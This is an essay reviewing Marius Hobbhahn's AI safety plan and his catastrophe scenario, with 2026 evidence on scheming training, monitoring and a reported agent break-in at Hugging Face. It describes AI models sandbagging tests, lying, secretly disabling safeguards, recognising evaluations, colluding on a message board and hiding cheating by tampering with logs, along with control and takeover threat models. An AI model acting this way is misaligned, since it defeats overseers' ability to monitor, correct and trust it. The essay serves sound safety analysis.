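Hobbhahn thought the outcome would be catastrophic unless companies achieved at least two things. The first was to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. He wanted security at level 4 or higher on the RAND Corporation's five-level scale by the time an AI could replace a top researcher. Otherwise someone could steal the weights, or the model could copy itself to outside computers, and nobody could make sure that the safety measures applied to the copy. Companies would also have to protect their algorithmic secrets and prevent employees from secretly retraining the model.

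The second condition is that the first AI to greatly speed up research, perhaps tenfold, is not scheming successfully. An AI that schemes could still meet this condition if people detected its scheming or stopped its plans from working.

That AI matters so much because Hobbhahn wanted it to do most of the safety research. He assumed that nobody would agree to stop racing, and that two or three years of human work would improve existing tools but bring no breakthrough in alignment. A trustworthy AI researcher could then do the equivalent of 100 years of human safety research in less than a year. Its results would help people align or control the next system and keep that system's weights secure. Alexander's hopeful case also relies on AIs helping with alignment, but Hobbhahn spends most of his post on how anyone could trust the first of them.

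This requires company leaders to use the AI for safety. Hobbhahn listed that among his assumptions, along with there being no war that would divert the work. Using the AI for safety is a lot to assume of a company that will accept only three months' delay, because it could use the same AI to improve its products.

### The two layers

Hobbhahn divided his measures into a first layer that he considered absolutely required and a second that was important but less urgent. He compared the whole plan to adding brakes to a car without yet considering seatbelts or airbags.

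The first layer begins with the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. Hobbhahn thought people were very lucky to be able to read so much of it. He wanted developers to keep it readable and faithful to the real causes of the model's behaviour, even if this doubled the cost of ordinary uses and raised the cost of high-stakes uses up to fivefold. If they succeeded, detailed monitoring of reasoning and actions would be the main defence. Small models could monitor larger ones, and simple probes could check a model's internal workings for signs of scheming at almost no extra cost.

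If the reasoning became unreadable, the main defence would be AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do, on the assumption that it may be scheming. The first layer also includes security, research on how scheming develops, and evaluations, or tests of what models can do and tend to do. Hobbhahn suggested searching 100 million real model responses for signs of scheming. He also wanted to know whether punishing a model for scheming makes it stop or just teaches it to hide the scheming better.

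The second layer includes better alignment training, continued research on interpretability and greater openness about companies' safety plans. It also includes a safety culture so strict that Hobbhahn thought only militaries might have one today. He doubted that companies could build it in time. As a fallback, he proposed that leaders agree on what evidence would make them pause, and then look for that evidence.

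Hobbhahn acknowledged that a company that refuses a delay of more than three months might also refuse to pay extra for readable reasoning, and that he had combined different defences without evidence that they fail independently. The lack of such evidence was also the weak point of the 2022 scenario with many safeguards. He suggested experiments to test, for example, whether the monitors that read a model's output miss the same cases as the probes that look inside it.

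### Objections to the plan

A commenter whom another reader calls Akash liked the post but noted that it leaves out governments. Hobbhahn assumed no major treaties or big new laws in the US and Britain, so the work fell to the companies. Akash found this assumption reasonable but thought the US government's reaction was very uncertain, because it had suddenly taken an interest in other security issues before, such as after the 11 September attacks. A plan centred on government would include explaining the risks to senior officials, preparing for emergencies and deciding what the other companies should do if one gets far ahead.

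Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see someone write such a plan in detail, and that a piece treating governance as the main lever might show which governance work to prioritise. This did not answer the objection, but he had asked for the best plan under pessimistic assumptions and had never argued that governments were unimportant. The gap still matters because in his own default scenario the US government and military protect the project.

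Other readers doubted that the first condition was achievable or sufficient. A former Google employee thought Google's security was already better than the government's. Another reader replied that, by Google's own safety framework, its current security was below RAND's level 3, and Hobbhahn was asking for level 4. A third warned that even perfect protection of a company's own model might not be enough, because an employee could leak an idea for a better algorithm far more easily than a set of weights, and people might turn openly available models into dangerous ones.

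Another commenter broadly liked the plan but objected to its "doom mentality". Taken literally, Hobbhahn's words meant that catastrophe was very likely if a company kept the AI's reasoning readable and monitored it but had no second line of defence. The commenter thought these measures alone would very likely stop the first research-accelerating AI from scheming successfully, though what happened later would still be uncertain.

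On 4 January Hobbhahn conceded that this was fair. He meant that leaving out one of these measures would clearly raise the risk above the level that he, or humanity, should accept, and that this level was "significantly lower than 100%". Someone who refuses to accept a 5% chance of disaster could therefore support every measure in the first layer, so readers can infer little about Hobbhahn's P(doom) from the plan.

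### The forecast compared with 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long a skilled human would need. Its main figure, the "time horizon", is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Hobbhahn's forecast is about tasks that AI does "reliably", so the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is a better test, though even that allows one failure in five.

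He published the forecast after 2024 had ended, and his description of that year looks a little generous. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) shared METR's results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. GPT-5's time horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, and the best earlier models had reached 20. METR's tasks are not all machine learning engineering, so a score slightly under 30 minutes doesn't prove him wrong.

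Hobbhahn had expected AI to do engineering tasks of two to four hours reliably by 2025, which was clearly too early on reliability. GPT-5's horizon at 50% success was two hours and 17 minutes, within that range, but its 80% horizon was far below it. For a more direct comparison, OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October 2026 its agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them, up from 23% in March.

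Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running models for users.

METR's results for 2026 look much better for Hobbhahn. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models can now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could plausibly make horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but that the doubling time barely changed. If the same margin of error applies to the new tasks, the 27-hour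 horizon could really be 12 hours, which is still longer than the eight hours in the forecast.

But these models succeed only half the time at that length, and real work is harder for them. OpenAI's 46% would put its agents' horizon at around three hours or less. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that at 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecast of reliable eight-hour work in 2026 has therefore not come true inside OpenAI, though AI can often do much longer tasks when a computer can check the result.

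Hobbhahn also expected AI to sometimes do high-quality new research in 2026. It has done so in mathematics, but the evidence is weaker in machine learning, the field he had in mind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

The lack of judgment also makes 2027 look early for an AI that can replace a top researcher, though perhaps not by much. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

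Hobbhahn's expectation from December 2023 has held up worst. An AI that could automate most current jobs did not arrive before 2026 and still has not. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on work from Epoch, Hobbhahn's former employer. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt. Hobbhahn had given the possibility only "substantial" probability, so he was not necessarily unreasonable, but he overestimated how quickly AI would progress.

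The forecasts for 2028 to 2030 depend on whether AI research speeds itself up, and recent evidence supports him on this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before. METR thinks AI is probably the main reason this faster pace has continued.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster researchers must work for AI progress to double in speed. She assumes that half of progress normally comes from more computing power for training and half from better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement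 with the same computing power takes nine times the labour (three squared). Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times. She then raises her guess to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

This calculation is consistent with Besiroglu's argument about hardware, since roughly ten times the labour produces only twice the progress. But a shortage of chips has not prevented a large acceleration. Cotra says if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, which would be sooner than Hobbhahn forecast. The evidence for this is hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says much of it could be interpreted in several ways.

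## Hobbhahn's 2025 account of how AI goes wrong

Hobbhahn published *Catastrophe through Chaos* on 31 January 2025, four weeks after his plan for AI companies. It describes how he thought an AI catastrophe would probably come about if there were one, and leaves open how likely that is. He opened by saying that this was his median scenario for catastrophe, not his median overall, and he thought there were plausible futures in which AI development goes very well. He wrote the post in a personal capacity and claimed no credit for the ideas.

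Hobbhahn had expected something like Paul Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like", with scheming playing a bigger part much earlier. He now expected a mess in which nobody could point to a single thing that went wrong. He compared the mood to Cold War tension combined with the confusion at the start of the First World War.

### How the catastrophe unfolds

The story follows the same dates as his plan and depends on alignment being half solved. Companies can make transformative AI behave roughly as they intend, which makes it enormously valuable, but nobody knows how to align superintelligence reliably. If alignment were worse than this, companies would get little use out of their models and have less reason to hurry.

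The models still make things up occasionally and sometimes learn goals slightly different from those intended. Developers monitor their reasoning and actions, which catches many mistakes but not all. Accidents cause financial losses and deaths. Each time, the safeguards seem good enough to justify releasing the next model. Developers argue that every new technology causes accidents, as self-driving cars do, and Hobbhahn concedes that in a strict sense they are right. The early systems do more good than harm, but the critics are worried about the more capable ones that will follow.

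People get used to scheming in the same way. AI agents notice that safeguards are slowing them down, secretly try to turn them off, and lie to users and developers. They either don't try to seize extreme power or get caught when they do. Developers who are asked why they still use such systems answer that the models are "also really good at coding". One reader inferred a general rule: if people deploy every AI that is good for humanity in the near term, which is very reasonable from many points of view, they won't slow down until it is too late.

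Competition makes it harder to stop. At least three companies are within six months of each other, and they copy one another's improvements within a few months because researchers change jobs and details leak. Their leaders know they are racing and need investors for the next, larger model. Hobbhahn thinks it is extremely unlikely that any of them would voluntarily pause or merge with a rival.

Governments are not ready either. The United States has passed no major law on the safety of the most advanced models, and European rules are too weak to prevent a catastrophe. Most people dislike AI, but the political pressure is mainly about jobs, and politicians are afraid of overregulating an industry that makes the country richer. The armed forces take AI seriously as a strategic technology, but they share control with the companies, which leaves both unsure who is responsible for what. The president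 has no emergency plan.

Superintelligence then follows transformative AI within six months to three years. Humans still have a lot of influence during this time, but they have to make decisions under great pressure. Hobbhahn expects five dangers to become serious at about the same time:

- a war, because one country has gained a decisive advantage in AI or another fears that it will
- deliberate misuse, such as a country or organisation creating a new pandemic
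- a company that becomes too powerful for any government to control
- a country that uses superintelligence to take power over all the others
- an AI that no person, company or government controls

Any of these could cause the catastrophe. Four of them could happen even if every AI did exactly what its operators wanted, so a reader could accept Alexander's whole argument about alignment and still find Hobbhahn's story convincing. Alexander thinks gradual progress gives helpful AIs time to work on alignment, but in Hobbhahn's account it also gives companies and governments time to make one another's situation worse.

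Because so many things could go wrong in Hobbhahn's story, it is hard to refute or prepare for. He himself called it unsatisfying. He would have preferred one decisive problem, so that he could work backwards from it and concentrate on a few solutions.

Hobbhahn suggested that more people working on AI safety should switch to "triage mode" as the evidence for short timelines grows. He thought there was no longer time to reach a world with very low risk, so people could only reduce the risk as they went along. A project without a clear way to have an effect within a year seemed unlikely to both succeed as research and be used in practice. He didn't think everyone should switch, since his dates could be wrong and some research takes many years.

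A commenter who agreed with him proposed setting up emergency response teams in advance. The commenter had nearly founded one three years earlier with a grant from the cryptocurrency company FTX, but FTX never paid the grant. Other funders had turned down requests of $200,000 to $500,000 while spending tens of millions on evaluations. Another reader thought it might be possible to improve the incentives, perhaps if one person or organisation patiently steered the most important negotiations towards minimal agreements. If that worked, it would reduce several of the five dangers.

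Some readers disagreed about the dates. One considered this the most likely form of catastrophe but gave the timeline only a 35–40% chance of being right, and was more optimistic about using AI to automate alignment research. Another said AI still couldn't reliably do engineering tasks that took the commenter half an hour.

### Why accidents don't stop it

One reader noticed that the story assumes no warning shot. The reader thought that with such a gradual takeoff, misaligned AI would very probably kill a significant number of people before superintelligence arrived, and that this would change how everyone behaved.

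Hobbhahn replied on 2 February that the post already made this assumption explicit. His main point was that events that would seem like warning shots today, even "severe loss of life", will look small compared with the benefits of AI by then, so they will give nobody a reason to pause.

The reader was not persuaded, and argued that a chatbot talking a mentally unstable person into murder might not alarm the public, but dozens of deaths in a single incident would. The reader added that French voters had judged nuclear accidents minor compared with the benefits of nuclear energy, while Italian and German voters had decided the opposite. This is a strong objection because it shows that people don't always accept a technology with large benefits. Hobbhahn's argument is more convincing when applied to companies and governments, which profit from AI directly, and in his story ordinary people have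 almost no influence over them.

In 2022 Hobbhahn and his co-authors already considered regulation after an accident somewhat unlikely, but they assumed that a disaster would at least make people demand strict rules. By 2025 he doubted that even a disaster would create this demand, and he expected any rules to have much less time to work.

The accidents differ in size, however. Hobbhahn did not say in 2025 that people would ignore a disaster as large as the imaginary crash of 2022.

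### Training models not to scheme

The claim that alignment will be good enough to use but not good enough to trust comes from Hobbhahn's own field. In comments in November 2024, he said that it had become easier to state goals for an AI, but that outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a result whatever steps it took, might change those goals. His first point weakens one premise of the paperclip scenario, that nobody can express human values as a goal for a machine. The second means that a model could understand the stated goal perfectly and still learn to pursue a different one.

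In an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, recorded in September 2025, Hobbhahn explained how an AI could learn to seek resources and deceive people. Suppose a company trains an AI on very long tasks, such as curing cancer. Money, computer chips and access to laboratories help with almost any such task, so training repeatedly rewards the AI for getting them, and it gradually comes to want them for their own sake. People want the same things, and the AI finds that deceiving them sometimes works, so training rewards the deception too.

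Hobbhahn didn't think the models of 2025 had such consistent goals, but they did have preferences that nobody had given them. When Apollo told models that they would lose their mathematical ability if they did too well on a test, some deliberately got six of ten easy questions wrong.

Apollo and OpenAI then tested whether training could stop this kind of behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how they looked for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, and found them in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI then trained versions of two of its models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to refuse and alert humans if it can't comply.

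The teams used 26 evaluations, which other researchers had built separately and which covered more than 180 situations that were not in the training. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But a rate of 0.4% would mean 4,000 covert actions in a million such tasks, and some of the remaining failures were serious. In a separate test on conversations like those of ordinary ChatGPT users, the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI does not fully understand why this improvement was so much smaller.

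One possible reason is that the models recognised the tests. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and less common when they added such remarks. Hobbhahn told Wiblin that the share of cases in which a model remarked on being tested had risen from about 2% to 4% after the training. He thought this explained some of the improvement, but probably less than half. That seems reasonable, since a rise of two percentage points is small compared with the fall of 8 to 13 points in covert actions. However, a model could also recognise a test without writing it down.

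Hobbhahn's proposed solution is to use many different methods of detecting scheming and keep some of them entirely out of training. The held-out methods might reveal scheming by a model that has only learned to fool the others. This would also make it less likely that layered safeguards all fail together. He said the field was very far from having such a system.

Reading the models' reasoning, which his January plan treated as the main defence, is also becoming harder. Some of o3's reasoning contained phrases such as "disclaim overshadow intangible", and Hobbhahn could not tell whether the model was scheming. This strange language was there before the training, which had almost no effect on it. A year later, a senator asked him how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form humans could no longer clearly interpret. He answered "Minus 12 months," according to Liu (2026), in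 *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

The study supports the middle part of Hobbhahn's story quite well. Training made the models much better behaved, and so more useful, but gave no one a reliable way to tell whether they had become honest or just more careful. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that the organisation has since shifted its focus to whether and how scheming will arise in future systems, because evaluations of today's models can't predict what the next generation will do.

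### The account compared with 2026

The most serious incident so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chris Painter, METR's president, described it to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents to test their hacking skills. Around 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Liu reports that the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

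OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Hobbhahn, who testified at the same hearing, said of the recent incidents, "These are our warning shots," and added that people might not be so lucky next time. In 2025 he predicted that such incidents would not be enough to make people change course. His testimony doesn't contradict that prediction, because he was asking senators to treat the incidents as a reason to change course.

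Much of what followed fits that prediction. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, accused OpenAI of being "reckless" by continuing its tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. On 29 September, AI executives met with President Trump and signed a set of safety commitments, which he called "morally binding". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most Republicans at a hearing the next day stressed competition with China. Even Gary Peters, a Democrat, worried that the United States would fall behind if it slowed down and China did not. Kokotajlo's *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026) describes the companies' side of the same race, in which Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to reach superintelligence first by automating AI research.

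Members of Congress have proposed many laws but passed none of the main ones:

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let the government order companies to shut down or restrict dangerous models, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation |
| Hawley's liability bill | Make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | Have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control |

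Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the first of these within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it by the end of the year. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three more ambitious proposals, none of which was law by 4 December. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and in Hobbhahn's story superintelligence can arrive six months after transformative AI.

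Other events count against him. The break-in killed nobody and did far less damage than he had said people would tolerate, yet it led to a Senate investigation, several bipartisan bills, and lawsuits. An advocacy group sued OpenAI in September to stop its agents from entering other people's computers without permission, a case the company says is "completely without merit". California also sued on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported.

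The European Union can also do more than Hobbhahn's description suggests. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Some lawyers think an exemption for research puts the tests that went wrong outside the law. If they are right, that would support Hobbhahn's view that European rules would be too weak.

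He also expected political pressure to be mostly about jobs, but in September 2026 millions of people were alarmed about extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* traces this to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post with over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported the warning. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post had expected the public backlash to stay limited to complaints about AI art, energy use and silly mistakes for at least two more years, but it moved beyond them sooner.

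The timing suggests that the July accident did not cause this panic by itself. The biggest wave of public alarm came two months later, after people inside the industry said plainly how dangerous they thought AI was. Hobbhahn says little in his account about such warnings, which may be as important as accidents.

The events of 2026 are only an early test of Hobbhahn's claim, which was about a time when AI does most knowledge work and giving it up would be extremely costly. People found it easier to be angry with OpenAI in 2026 than they might in 2029. His account also allows for better regulation than existed in early 2025, as long as it remains inadequate. A binding federal law that slowed the leading companies would be much stronger evidence against his account than hearings and lawsuits.

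### Hobbhahn's probability of catastrophe

Hobbhahn does not appear to have published a P(doom). He gives no number in the 2025 post or in his January clarification about the word "catastrophe". Prospect's 2023 profile, *Can we make AI safe*, quotes an estimate by the head of Anthropic but none by Hobbhahn. In the profile, Hobbhahn said that "AI going wrong is a pretty strong motivation" and that he would argue for strong regulation at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

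Several prominent people have given more specific estimates. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, at 10–20% for human extinction, and Hubinger at over 10% within the next decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Hobbhahn's scenario is compatible with any of these figures. It also includes outcomes that some definitions of P(doom) leave out, such as a company or country seizing power while most people survive.
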